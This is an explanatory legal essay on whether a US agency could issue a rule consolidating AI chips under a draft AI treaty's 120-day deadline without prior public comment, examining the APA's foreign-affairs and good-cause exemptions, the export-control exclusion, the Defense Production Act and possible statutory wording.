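# Issuing AI chip consolidation rules without prior public comment: the foreign-affairs and good-cause exemptions in US law

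## The treaty deadline and the ordinary rulemaking procedure

US federal agencies make most of their binding regulations through notice and comment. The agency publishes a proposed rule, accepts comments from the public, answers the significant ones and issues the final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how agencies make rules and how courts review them, sets out these steps. It exempts some rules, including those that involve a foreign affairs function of the United States and those for which the agency shows good cause to skip the steps.

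Those two exemptions would matter a great deal if the United States joined an artificial intelligence (AI) treaty with a short deadline. Some AI safety researchers want governments to gather AI chips, the specialised processors that train and run AI models, into a limited number of facilities where inspectors can check how owners use them. One draft of such a treaty gives each government 120 days to do it. No treaty of this kind is in force, and talks between the US and China have not produced one. The two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). By the US government's account, they agreed in November to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

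### Why a treaty needs a statute and a rule

The chip article of the draft begins "Each Party shall ensure", which places the duty on the United States rather than on the company that owns the servers. If a firm in Ohio kept a hidden cluster of chips after the treaty entered into force, the United States would be in breach towards the other parties, but the firm would have broken no American law and federal prosecutors could not charge it. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), a treaty is domestic law only if Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or if the treaty itself shows that it should operate directly and the United States ratified it on those terms. The chip article appears to need a statute, because it tells governments to bring about a result and leaves them to choose the means.

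Congress can state the duty in general terms, set the penalties, and authorize an agency to make rules. The agency then writes the regulation, with the definitions, forms and dates that a chip owner needs to comply. A regulation issued under that authority has the force of law.

The United States has implemented earlier treaties through legislation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites two precedents. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed an implementation act in 1998 and the Department of Commerce issued regulations. After the United States ratified the Montreal Protocol, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to ban ozone-depleting substances. The paper also discusses the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause, which allows the government to seize private property for public purposes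 if it pays appropriate compensation, although the proposed agreement does not require governments to own the chips.

Congress could in principle write every detail into the statute, so that an agency had nothing to add. That might work for the first deadline, but not for later changes. The draft treaty lets the head of the treaty body immediately change what size of cluster the treaty covers when delay would pose a security risk. Such a change lapses after 30 days unless the treaty's council approves it. Congress cannot realistically amend a statute that quickly.

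### The draft treaty and its 120 days

The draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and exists in more than one version. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The article numbers and deadlines below come from that version. Its authors say they have no expertise in international law and that their numbers are best guesses.

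The central term is the covered chip cluster, which Article II defines as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 processors. One H100 performs 990 trillion operations per second at 16-bit precision, so the threshold is 15,840 trillion. Chips count together if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to share a workload. Three standard servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are a covered cluster. Two such servers equal the threshold but do not exceed it. However, Article V expressly exempts only chips with less capacity than 16 H100s, so the draft does not settle how to treat an owner with two full servers, and a regulation would have to do so.

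Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, compares the threshold to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. Any rule that follows the draft would therefore apply well beyond the few companies that build frontier models, to owners no agency could list in advance. In its notes on the draft, If Anyone Builds It says that sites with 100,000 chips are easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably are too, but that finding sites with fewer than 100 may become quite difficult.

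Article V puts four duties on each government that bear on timing:

- Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, it must locate, inventory and consolidate all covered chip clusters into facilities that it has declared to the treaty body, the International Superintelligence Agency.
- Within the same 120 days, it must hand over a register of the clusters, with the location, type, quantity, serial numbers where available and interconnections of the chips.
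- It must update the register at least every 90 days.
- It must give the treaty body at least 14 days' notice before chips change hands or places, and let inspectors observe the transfer.

Consolidation may leave a large data centre where it is, under private ownership, once the government has declared it and inspectors can monitor it. Smaller clusters may have to move into a larger facility, where their owners would keep using them remotely, much as cloud customers do now. *If Anyone Builds It* expects that governments could locate the large sites in days or weeks, but that moving chips could take longer because the receiving facilities may first need more space. The notes describe a staged alternative, with 10 days for sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents and another 30 days for sites above 10,000, but say it would give states more opportunities to hide chips.

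The later texts do not relax the deadline. MIRI's fuller version, the November 2025 report by Scher and colleagues, keeps the 16-chip threshold and both 120-day limits. It replaces the International Superintelligence Agency with a Coalition Technical Body under a council that at first consists of the United States and China. It also requires the new body to approve each transfer in advance, whereas the website version only lets inspectors observe. An owner who has to move chips before day 120 would therefore also need to obtain approval within that time. The 2026 summary repeats the threshold and the duty to consolidate but does not mention the 120-day limits.

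The website version has no article on entry into force, so the 120 days run from a date that the draft leaves open. This gap matters more to an American agency than most of the text. If negotiators put six months between signature and entry into force, the agency would have six months of lead time to propose a rule in the ordinary way. If the treaty took effect on ratification in the middle of a crisis, the agency might have no lead time.

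### The consolidation rule

The consolidation rule is a hypothetical regulation for testing US law against this deadline. A federal agency issues it under a statute that authorizes the agency to carry out the treaty. Some of the rule's terms come from the draft, and others are assumptions that fill gaps in it.

| Point | Consolidation rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Who must declare | Anyone who owns or operates a covered chip cluster in the United States | Draft treaty's definition |
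| Contents of the declaration | Location, type, quantity, serial numbers and interconnections of the chips | Draft treaty's register |
| Deadline to declare | 30 days after the rule takes effect, with updates in time for each 90-day register | 30 days assumed; 90 days from the draft |
| What must move | Clusters outside declared facilities, by day 120 after the treaty enters into force; large data centres stay in place under monitoring | Draft treaty and its notes |
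| What owners may not do | Split up, hide or reassign chips to escape the threshold, or transfer chips without advance notice | Draft treaty, which puts these duties on governments |
| Penalties | Civil fines, and criminal penalties for wilful violations, at the level the statute sets | Assumed |

The last row is an assumption because Article V contains no penalties. Article IX of the draft requires each party to amend its statutes as necessary to penalise banned AI research, but the draft has no matching clause for chips. An American agency could not create penalties for chip violations on its own, because it can attach to a rule only the penalties that Congress has provided for.

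### Notice and comment, step by step

Section 553 of title 5 of the U.S. Code sets out the ordinary rulemaking procedure. Under subsection (b), the agency publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must state the time, place and nature of the proceedings, cite the legal authority for the rule, and give either the terms of the proposed rule or a description of the subjects and issues involved. Since 2023 it must also include the web address of a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words.

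An agency may skip publishing notice of a proposed rule if it names everyone subject to the rule and serves them personally, or if they otherwise have actual notice. That would be easy with a dozen cloud companies, but it would not work for the consolidation rule because the agency needs the declarations to learn who many of the owners are. This exception also replaces only the published notice, not the opportunity to comment.

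Subsection (c) then gives interested persons the chance to submit written data, views or arguments. The agency may also hold an oral hearing. After considering the submissions, it issues the final rule with a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose. Subsection (d) requires the agency to publish the final rule at least 30 days before it takes effect. There are exceptions for rules that relieve a restriction, for interpretative rules and policy statements, and for good cause. The consolidation rule imposes restrictions and binds the public, so only the good-cause exception could apply.

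The agency could publish guidance at once, because subsection (b) does not apply to interpretative rules or general statements of policy. Guidance might persuade the large operators to begin their inventories early, but it would not compel anyone. The Congressional Research Service explained in *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* that such documents do not regulate public conduct with the force of law.

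Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period. The law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, in *"Foreign Affairs" Assertion May Impact Public Comment, Timing for U.S. Trade Rules*, describes the usual practice as at least 30 days of comment, followed by another 30 days before the rule takes effect. That makes at least 60 days, not counting the weeks in which the agency drafts the proposal, reads the comments, answers the significant ones and rewrites the rule.

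Even the shortest ordinary rulemaking would take too long to meet the treaty's 120-day deadline. If the agency published its proposal on the day the treaty entered into force, the comment period and the delay before the rule took effect would take 60 days, and the owners' declarations would take another 30. The agency would have 30 days left to analyze the comments, draft the final rule and have the chips moved, and some of those moves would have to wait for 14-day transfer notices. For a major rule, one with large economic effects, the Congressional Review Act normally delays the effective date by 60 days instead of 30. That would use up all 120 days and leave no time for the remaining work. An agency that began work before the treaty entered into force would have more time, and the detailed calendar depends heavily on that head start.

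The problem would also recur. The head of the treaty body can order a 30-day change to the cluster threshold, which would expire at about the time an ordinary comment period on it closed.

### The two exemptions and the interim final rule

The foreign affairs exemption, in section 553(a)(1), has a wider effect than the good-cause exemption. Section 553 does not apply "to the extent" that a rule involves military or foreign affairs functions. Where the exemption applies, the agency is free of all the section's requirements: notice, comment, the statement of basis and purpose, the 30-day delay and the public's right to petition for a change. The text does not require the agency to make any finding first. But the words "to the extent" suggest that one part of a rule may qualify while another does not, and courts disagree about how closely a rule must relate to diplomacy. An agency that relies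 on the exemption still needs a statute that authorizes the rule.

Under the good cause exception in section 553(b)(B), an agency can skip notice and comment if it finds that notice and public procedure are "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". It must include the finding and a brief statement of reasons in the rule. It cannot use the exception where another statute requires notice or a hearing. The 30-day delay has its own good cause clause, in subsection (d), and some courts apply a less demanding test to it. Agencies often skip the proposal stage. The Congressional Research Service cites a government audit which found that, between 2003 and 2010, agencies issued about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules without a proposal, and that good cause was their most frequent justification. Courts nevertheless read the exception narrowly, and they usually require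 more than a deadline, which is the first reason an agency would give for skipping comment on a consolidation rule.

An agency that skips prior comment can still take comments later by issuing an interim final rule, which binds at once, invites comments after publication and can be revised in response. The agency still needs good cause, the foreign affairs exemption or a statute that waives the procedure, but making the rule interim can help its case. Courts have sometimes accepted good cause for an immediate interim rule when the agency allowed comment on the final one. In other cases, they have accepted that there was an emergency but seen no reason why the agency could not issue a temporary rule and put a lasting version through notice and comment. For the consolidation rule, later comments could still correct the treatment of an owner with exactly 16 chips or the contents of the 90-day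 updates, but they would be less help to a laboratory that had already shipped its servers to someone else's facility.

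## Choosing the statute: laws that already remove the APA's requirements

An agency needs neither the foreign affairs exemption nor good cause if the statute authorizing its rule already exempts the rule from the APA. The broadest such statute relevant to chips is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to restrict sales of advanced chips abroad. Government lawyers would probably look at ECRA first because BIS has regulations that define AI hardware and staff who understand it.

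### The export control exclusion

50 U.S.C. 4821(a) provides that, with two exceptions for penalty proceedings, what an agency does under ECRA "shall not be subject to" section 551, sections 553 to 559, or sections 701 to 706 of title 5 of the U.S. Code. Section 553 contains the rulemaking procedure, and the sections after it deal mainly with formal hearings. Sections 701 to 706 let people sue an agency that has harmed them and list the grounds on which a court may set aside the agency's action. Congress therefore freed BIS from the duty to consult the public and removed the usual route for challenging its rules in court, although some review survives.

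The exclusion is much safer for an agency than either of the APA's own exemptions because a challenger has no finding to attack. BIS does not have to find an emergency, give reasons for skipping comment, or connect its rule to diplomacy.

The remaining conditions are light. Under section 4821(c), the President must notify one Senate and one House committee before amending the export regulations and explain the purpose of the amendments, but the subsection sets no minimum notice period. Section 4821 contains nothing about public comment. The Export Administration Act of 1979, which ECRA largely replaced, declared that Congress wanted export controls issued in proposed form where practicable, with a meaningful opportunity to comment. ECRA requires a notice and comment period only in the process for identifying "emerging and foundational technologies" (50 U.S.C. 4817), and BIS can control chips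 under its general powers without using that process. The exclusion does not mention the Congressional Review Act, so whether that Act's 60-day delay for major rules applies is a separate question.

### Two BIS rules from 2025

BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule a week before the Biden administration ended. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, with countries sorted into tiers. It would also have placed new controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some AI models. BIS cited ECRA's exclusion and issued the rule as an interim final rule. It took effect on 13 January 2025, two days before it appeared in the Federal Register.

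The law firm Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) says that companies had until 15 May to comply and that comments were due by the same day. Companies were therefore preparing to comply while the comment period was still open. *Advanced compute resources*, a guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes the grace period as 120 days from publication, with 365 days for a few provisions. The draft treaty also allows 120 days, but owners would have to declare their hardware and, in many cases, ship it to another building, whereas BIS gave companies that time to adapt to new licence requirements.

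In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised to formalize the rescission in the Federal Register, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS formally rescinded the rule on 19 November 2026 as part of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), another interim final rule, which took effect on publication and allowed 60 days for comments afterwards.

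BIS could have repealed the rule without notice on any day in those 18 months, so section 553 did not cause the delay. In the meantime, companies did not know which parts of the rule still applied. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lack of clarity about provisions that had written earlier BIS guidance into law, and notes that the November rule kept some of them. That kind of uncertainty would cost an owner who had already moved servers to comply with a consolidation rule more than it would cost an exporter waiting to learn which licence to request.

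BIS's affiliates rule is closer to the treaty case, because the government suspended it as part of an international bargain. BIS uses the Entity List to name foreign organisations that need special licences to receive American goods. The rule automatically extended the list's restrictions to any company owned 50% or more by listed entities (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). BIS published it as an interim final rule on 30 September 2025. It had taken effect the day before, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

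A month later, American and Chinese negotiators reached a trade agreement in South Korea. On 1 November the White House announced that BIS would suspend the rule for a year from 10 November, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *White House Announces One Year Suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule* (2025). China agreed, among other things, to issue general licences for exports of rare earths, gallium and germanium to American users. BIS implemented the suspension through its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2025), which the Federal Register printed on 12 November, two days after the suspension began.

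Both governments then extended their suspensions. BIS extended its suspension from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked to the trade truce. On the day the American extension took effect, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would suspend export controls on 16 American entities for another two months, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026).

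The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) cites section 1762 of ECRA, the exclusion's number in the public law, as the reason for omitting notice, comment and the delay before a rule takes effect. It makes no finding of good cause, does not invoke foreign affairs, and does not mention China or the talks. BIS also put off considering the comments it had received on the affiliates rule until a later rulemaking. Because no law required a proposed rule, BIS did not have to prepare the analysis of effects on small organisations that the Regulatory Flexibility Act otherwise requires. For a consolidation rule, that analysis would cover many of the smaller owners, such as start-ups with a few servers.

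The affiliates rule is better evidence of what the exclusion allows than its suspension is, because the rule imposed new restrictions on companies a day before its official publication. The suspension came nine days after the White House announcement, but it relieved a restriction, so the APA's 30-day delay would not have applied anyway. Sanctions and arms-export rules can take effect about as quickly, but they rely on the APA's own foreign affairs exemption, which a court may examine.

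### Moving chips between American buildings

ECRA's exclusion covers only functions that an agency exercises under ECRA, so BIS could use it for the consolidation rule only if ECRA gave BIS the power to order the consolidation. On the ordinary reading, ECRA does not give BIS that power.

The act authorizes BIS to regulate "exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)" of items subject to US jurisdiction. An export leaves the United States, and a reexport goes from one foreign country to another. BIS's regulations define an in-country transfer as a change of end use or end user within the same foreign country. A university that sends its servers from Ohio to a monitored facility in Virginia therefore does none of the three.

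BIS would have some arguments for a wider reading. Its regulations cover every item inside the United States and treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as an export, so the law already applies to some transfers that never cross the border. ECRA also grants a general power to take any other action necessary to carry out the act. BIS could argue that it cannot stop chip smuggling unless it knows where the chips are, and that chips in a monitored facility are harder to smuggle.

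The argument has some force for a duty to keep records or report where chips are, but it is much weaker for compulsory relocation. A power to take necessary steps must serve the purposes of the act, and the consolidation rule would restrict how Americans use chips at home even if nobody tried to export one. Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency could claim a power of great economic and political significance. An order to relocate privately owned computers throughout the country would probably need such authorization.

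BIS's newest chip rule extends the agency's control over how chips are used, but only abroad. Since November 2026, an overseas data centre has needed a licence if it starts to provide large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, even when the centre's owner took no part in the original purchase from the United States. Much like the draft treaty, the rule adds up the capacity of facilities that are networked to work as one, but its threshold is far higher. BIS measures performance by multiplying a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and its limit of 12 million is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s, against 16 in the treaty. BIS could use the same definitions in a consolidation rule, but it would need another statute to authorise that rule. Even for data centres abroad, Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about past arrangements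 "significant but contestable".

If BIS relied on ECRA anyway and a court disagreed, the rule would lose both its exemption from comment and its legal authority, and consulting the public would not restore that authority. BIS could still use ECRA for a companion measure. On the day the treaty was signed, it could require a licence for exports of used AI servers, without notice, so that owners could not ship their clusters overseas before the consolidation deadline.

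### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) does reach domestic industry. It lets the President allocate materials and facilities, finance production for national defence, and require companies to put government orders first. Its own rulemaking procedure, in 50 U.S.C. 4559, is stricter than ECRA's exclusion but quicker than the APA's.

Under that section of the U.S. Code, regulations issued under the DPA are exempt from sections 551 through 559 of title 5. The agency must publish them in the Federal Register and allow at least 30 days for comment. It must consider every comment and publish written responses with the final regulation. The APA's judicial review provisions, sections 701 through 706, still apply. Congress adopted this arrangement in 1992. Before then, the DPA exempted regulations from almost all of the APA, and an agency only had to state that it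 had consulted industry or that special circumstances had made consultation impracticable.

The DPA procedure would save the agency about a month, because the exemption also removes the APA's 30-day wait between a rule's publication and its effective date. If the agency published its proposal on the day the treaty entered into force and needed ten days after the comment period to write its responses, the rule could bind on day 40, and owners would declare their chips by day 70. That would leave 50 days for the moves, compared with fewer than 30 under the APA.

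The DPA also lets an agency waive the comment period at first, if the responsible official finds that "urgent and compelling circumstances" make comment impracticable and publishes that finding with brief reasons. The regulation must be temporary, and the public must have at least 30 days to comment before any regulation becomes final. This resembles an interim final rule with good cause, but the grounds are narrower because the APA also excuses an agency when public procedure would be "contrary to the public interest", for instance if advance warning would let owners hide their chips. Under the DPA, the agency would have to explain why that risk made comment impracticable. It would also have to defend using a temporary regulation to move chips permanently.

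The DPA's powers fit only part of the consolidation rule. They fit the declarations best, because the act lets the government collect information from industry. In September 2024 BIS used that power to propose requiring quarterly reports from companies developing the most advanced AI models or acquiring large computing clusters. It allowed 30 days for comment, the DPA's minimum. BIS never completed the reporting rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

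To relocate chips, the agency would have to rely on the power to allocate materials and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), current law requires the President to find first that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs without seriously disrupting the civilian market. Congress wrote this test for shortages, such as a lack of steel for tanks, but the treaty addresses the danger of private owners having chips that inspectors cannot see. A lawyer could argue that treaty compliance is itself a matter of national defence, but would still have to explain what supply the military was missing.

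The DPA is also temporary. Most of it lapsed at the end of September 2025, and agencies could not issue new priority-rated contracts during the gap, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. Congress later revived it until 30 September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), drafted for a stopgap funding bill, moves the date to 11 December 2026. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill passed the House on 1 September and became law the next day. The government was still using the act on 8 October, when President Trump announced up to $150 million for refineries, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026). In early December 2026 the DPA therefore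 appears to be in force, but it will expire within days unless Congress extends it again.

A House bill would extend the act to September 2031 and limit the power over priorities to national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies that the government has formally declared. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April, but the Congressional Research Service found no matching Senate bill as of August. A president who joined an AI treaty during a crisis could probably meet the new condition by declaring a national emergency. The expiry date would be harder to manage, because the U.S. Code ends the act's main powers and its rulemaking procedure together, and the treaty's duties would outlast both.

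### What Congress could write

Neither act clearly authorizes the whole consolidation rule, so the agency would need an implementing act, and Congress could set the rulemaking procedure in that act. But under 5 U.S.C. 559, a later statute may supersede or modify the APA only "to the extent that it does so expressly".

This rule exists because the APA supplies a common procedure for nearly every federal agency. Congress often gives agencies short deadlines and broad powers. If courts treated each of these as an implied exemption, agencies could skip public comment in many cases where Congress had never considered the matter. In *Marcello v. Bonds* (1955), a case about deportation hearings, the Supreme Court held that exemptions from the APA are "not lightly to be presumed". But it found one in that case because Congress had written a detailed substitute procedure, and it did not insist on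 particular words. One Congress cannot bind the next, so courts use section 559 as a guide to interpretation and look for strong evidence that Congress meant to displace the APA.

Congress has four main options, which it could draft along these lines.

| Option | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Express exemption | "Section 553 of title 5, United States Code, shall not apply to regulations under this Act during the year after the treaty enters into force. Chapter 7 of that title shall apply." |
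| Interim final rule by a date | "Notwithstanding section 553 of title 5, the Secretary shall publish interim final regulations within 15 days after the treaty enters into force, effective on publication. The Secretary shall then accept comments for 60 days and publish final regulations within 180 days." |
| Short comment period | "In place of the procedures in section 553 of title 5, the Secretary shall publish proposed regulations, accept comments for 15 days, and publish final regulations, effective on publication, within 45 days after the treaty enters into force." |
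| Silence | "The Secretary shall prescribe regulations to carry out this Act." |

An express exemption gives the agency the most certainty, and Congress can write one in a sentence. For example, the U.S. Code's *Nonapplicability of administrative procedure provisions*, in a law on personnel security at the National Security Agency, exempts any use of the powers in that part of the law from both the APA's procedures and its chapter on judicial review. The wording in the table is narrower, because it keeps judicial review and expires after a year. Congress could reach a similar result by adding the consolidation power to ECRA, where the existing exclusion would cover it, but chip owners would then also lose APA review. The main objection to any exemption is that the agency could finish its work without hearing from the people it regulates, and might therefore miss problems such as the draft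 treaty's gap for owners with exactly 16 H100s.

A statute that directs an agency to issue interim final rules keeps public comment but moves it to after the rule takes effect. If the agency published the rule on day 15 and owners declared their chips by day 45, the owners would have 75 days to move the chips. Courts have accepted such directions when Congress made them mandatory. In *Asiana Airlines v. FAA* (1998), Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to publish a fee schedule as an interim final rule, then seek comment and issue a final rule. The federal appeals court in Washington asked whether these procedures were "so clearly different from those required by the APA" that Congress must have meant to replace the normal ones, and held that they were.

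A loosely worded permission is riskier. In *California v. Azar* (2018), another appeals court held that health insurance statutes allowing officials to issue any interim final rules they thought appropriate did not excuse them from prior notice and comment. An implementing act should therefore use "shall", set a date, name section 553 and describe the later comment period. Even then, comments that arrive on day 75 would be too late to help owners who had already moved their chips.

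A short comment period would let owners point out mistakes before they had to act, and would give the agency a record of objections and answers to show a court. Under the timetable in the table, the rule would bind on day 45 and the declarations would arrive by day 75, leaving 45 days for the moves. But 15 days is very little time for a small laboratory to find a lawyer and describe its equipment, and publication would warn anyone who wanted to split up or hide a cluster. Congress could reduce that last risk by writing the act to ban transfers from the day it passed.

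Some of the information in this process would be sensitive, such as the location of clusters and the security of the facilities that receive them. The Atomic Energy Act offers a model. Under the U.S. Code's *Applicability of administrative procedure provisions; definitions*, the APA applies to actions under that act, but the regulator must create parallel procedures to protect any secret nuclear or defence information involved. A similar clause would let the agency take public comments on definitions and deadlines while discussing security in private.

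Congress could also combine these options. It could order an interim final rule for the first consolidation, require a short comment period for later amendments, and exempt the treaty body's 30-day changes to the cluster threshold. This would remove prior comment only for urgent decisions. But it would take longer to negotiate than a one-sentence provision, and a Congress hurrying to approve a treaty might leave procedure out of the statute altogether.

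A bill that doesn't mention the APA avoids a dispute over public participation that could delay its passage, and it keeps the normal procedure for rules that turn out not to be urgent. The agency could still use the foreign affairs exemption or the good cause exception, but it would have to prove that one of them applied. Challengers could argue that Congress knew about the 120-day deadline when it passed the act and chose to leave the APA in place. The agency's stronger reply would be that a rule written to carry out a treaty involves a foreign affairs function, which section 553 already exempts.

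## What counts as a foreign affairs function

Whether that reply succeeds depends on a phrase the APA does not define. Section 553(a)(1) lifts the rulemaking procedure for rules that involve a "foreign affairs function" or a military one. Section 553(a)(2) does the same for internal management, personnel, public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts.

The exemption frees a rule from notice and comment and from the 30-day delay before it takes effect. An agency that qualified could therefore publish the consolidation rule and make it binding the same day, unless another statute imposed a delay. Unlike ECRA's exclusion, the exemption leaves the APA's judicial review provisions in force, so a chip owner could sue and a court would decide whether the agency was entitled to skip the procedure.

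The exemption applies only "to the extent" that a rule involves a foreign affairs function, so it could also cover only part of the consolidation rule. The 16-chip threshold and the 120-day limit come from the treaty, but the agency chose to give owners 30 days to declare their chips. A court could exempt the provisions that the treaty requires and still require comment on those that the agency added.

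### The drafts of 1945

Stephen Migala (2024), in *The Lost History of the APA's Foreign Affairs Exception*, used archival documents to trace the origin of the phrase "foreign affairs function". Migala is a lawyer at the State Department, which relies on the exemption more than most agencies, but wrote the article in a personal capacity. An exemption for "the conduct of foreign affairs" first appeared in 1937, a year after the Supreme Court called the president the nation's "sole organ" in foreign relations in *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* Each of the main bills that led to the APA contained a version of the exemption.

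The bill that senators introduced in January 1945 exempted rules to the extent that there was "directly involved any military, naval, or diplomatic function". After agencies commented on the bill, the committee dropped "directly" and replaced "diplomatic" with "foreign affairs" in its revised print that May. Both changes broadened the exemption, and Congress enacted them in 1946.

The committees that sent the bill to the full House and Senate nevertheless described the exemptions more narrowly. The House committee wrote in its report that they applied only where the subject was "clearly and directly involved", and the Senate committee wrote "directly involved". The Senate committee also explained that foreign affairs functions were those that "so affect relations with other governments" that, for example, public rulemaking would clearly provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences".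 The House committee used almost the same example.

Migala draws on George Shepherd's history of the APA to argue that the mismatch was deliberate. In this account, members of Congress who could not get stricter text past the Roosevelt and Truman administrations put restrictive language in the reports instead, hoping that courts would later adopt it. The executive branch had its own interpretation, and in a 1947 manual on the APA, the Attorney General advised that the exemption covered "most functions of the State Department" and the foreign affairs functions of any other agency.

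Neither the reports nor the manual is neutral evidence, because each side was trying to influence how judges would read a compromise. The drafting changes are better evidence, since Congress voted on the text that resulted from them. But they show only that Congress wanted something broader than "directly involved" and "diplomatic", not how much broader. Jean Binkovitz and Eric Eisner use the same history to reach the opposite conclusion. Their article, published by the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA 2024), presents the APA's legislative history as a tool to minimize the government's use of the exemption.

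Migala counts only six cases between 1946 and 1979 that dealt with the exemption in substance. A court found that it did not apply in only one of them, which was about an immigration rule. By the end of 2023 there were around 40 cases. The number grew as agencies with no diplomatic mission, especially in immigration, began to claim the exemption. Judges who wanted to limit the exemption found two ways to do so in the committee reports.

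### The undesirable consequences test

In *Yassini v. Crosland* (1980), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld an order from the Iran hostage crisis that cut short the time some Iranians had been given to leave the United States. Immigration officials had issued the order without notice and comment, and the court held that both the foreign affairs exemption and the good cause exception allowed this. But it warned in a footnote that the foreign affairs exemption would become "distended" if it covered the immigration service's actions generally, because immigration matters typically implicate foreign affairs. To prevent that, the court turned the Senate committee's example into a requirement that the government show that public rulemaking would provoke definitely undesirable international consequences.

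*Rajah v. Mukasey* (2008) describes more fully what such consequences might be. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government required men from certain, mostly Muslim-majority countries to register with immigration officials. The appeals court for the Second Circuit, which includes New York, found three problems with holding a comment period first. The government might have had to reveal sensitive foreign intelligence to explain why it had chosen a country. A public debate about whether a country's citizens were dangerous could have damaged relations with that country. And the process would have been slow at a time when the government was trying to prevent another attack.

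All three harms come from the procedure. The agency must therefore show that publishing a proposal, debating it in public or waiting for comments would cause trouble abroad, not just that the rule itself is important to foreign policy.

For the consolidation rule, the most obvious harm from public comment would be delay. If the comment period made the United States miss the 120-day deadline, other parties could accuse it of a breach and slow down their own consolidation. This argument would be much weaker if the treaty had allowed six months between signature and entry into force and the agency had not used that time. The agency might also argue that publicly explaining how it finds hidden clusters would help other governments hide theirs. That argument would cover the rule's detection provisions, but probably not the form on which a university lists its chips' serial numbers.

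### The clearly and directly involved test

Other courts ask whether the rule clearly and directly involves a foreign affairs function, regardless of what effects a comment period would have. Judge Timothy Kelly of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia gave the fullest defence of this test in *E.B. v. U.S. Department of State* in February 2022.

The case concerned the annual lottery through which people from countries with low emigration to the United States can apply for immigrant visas. Before 2019, entrants needed a passport only if they won and applied for a visa. The State Department then required everyone to have one before entering, to reduce fraud. It invoked the foreign affairs exemption to issue the change as an interim final rule, which took effect on publication, and accepted comments for 30 days afterwards. Two entrants in Africa who could not afford a passport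 just to enter the lottery sued, along with their relatives in the United States.

Judge Kelly interpreted the phrase in two parts. For "to the extent that there is involved", Kelly followed *Humana of South Carolina v. Califano* (1978), a case about the neighbouring exemption for benefits, where the same words apply. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, had held that the words cover a subject only when it is "clearly and directly involved" in the rule. For "foreign affairs function", Kelly consulted a 1945 dictionary and concluded that the term means activities characteristic of the conduct of international relations.

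The passport rule failed this test. It set a new condition for private individuals because of the department's own concerns about fraud, and no agreement with another country required it. The department argued that the lottery creates goodwill abroad. Kelly answered that the exemption depends on the rule, not the wider programme, and that goodwill among foreign citizens is not diplomacy. Congress had exempted foreign affairs "functions", and it could have used a word like "effects" or "implications" if it had meant to exempt every rule that affects foreign affairs.

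Kelly gave three reasons for rejecting the undesirable consequences test:

- The test comes from a committee report and has no basis in the words of the statute.
- It would make the exemption redundant, because an agency that could prove such consequences would already have good cause to skip comment.
- The Second Circuit applies it only to rules with an indirect connection to international relations, whereas *Humana* requires a clear and direct connection in every case.

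The second reason is weaker than it looks, because the foreign affairs exemption would still have separate effects under the undesirable consequences test, even though it would overlap heavily with good cause. It does not require the published finding that good cause does, and it also lifts parts of section 553 that good cause leaves in place, such as the public's right to petition for changes.

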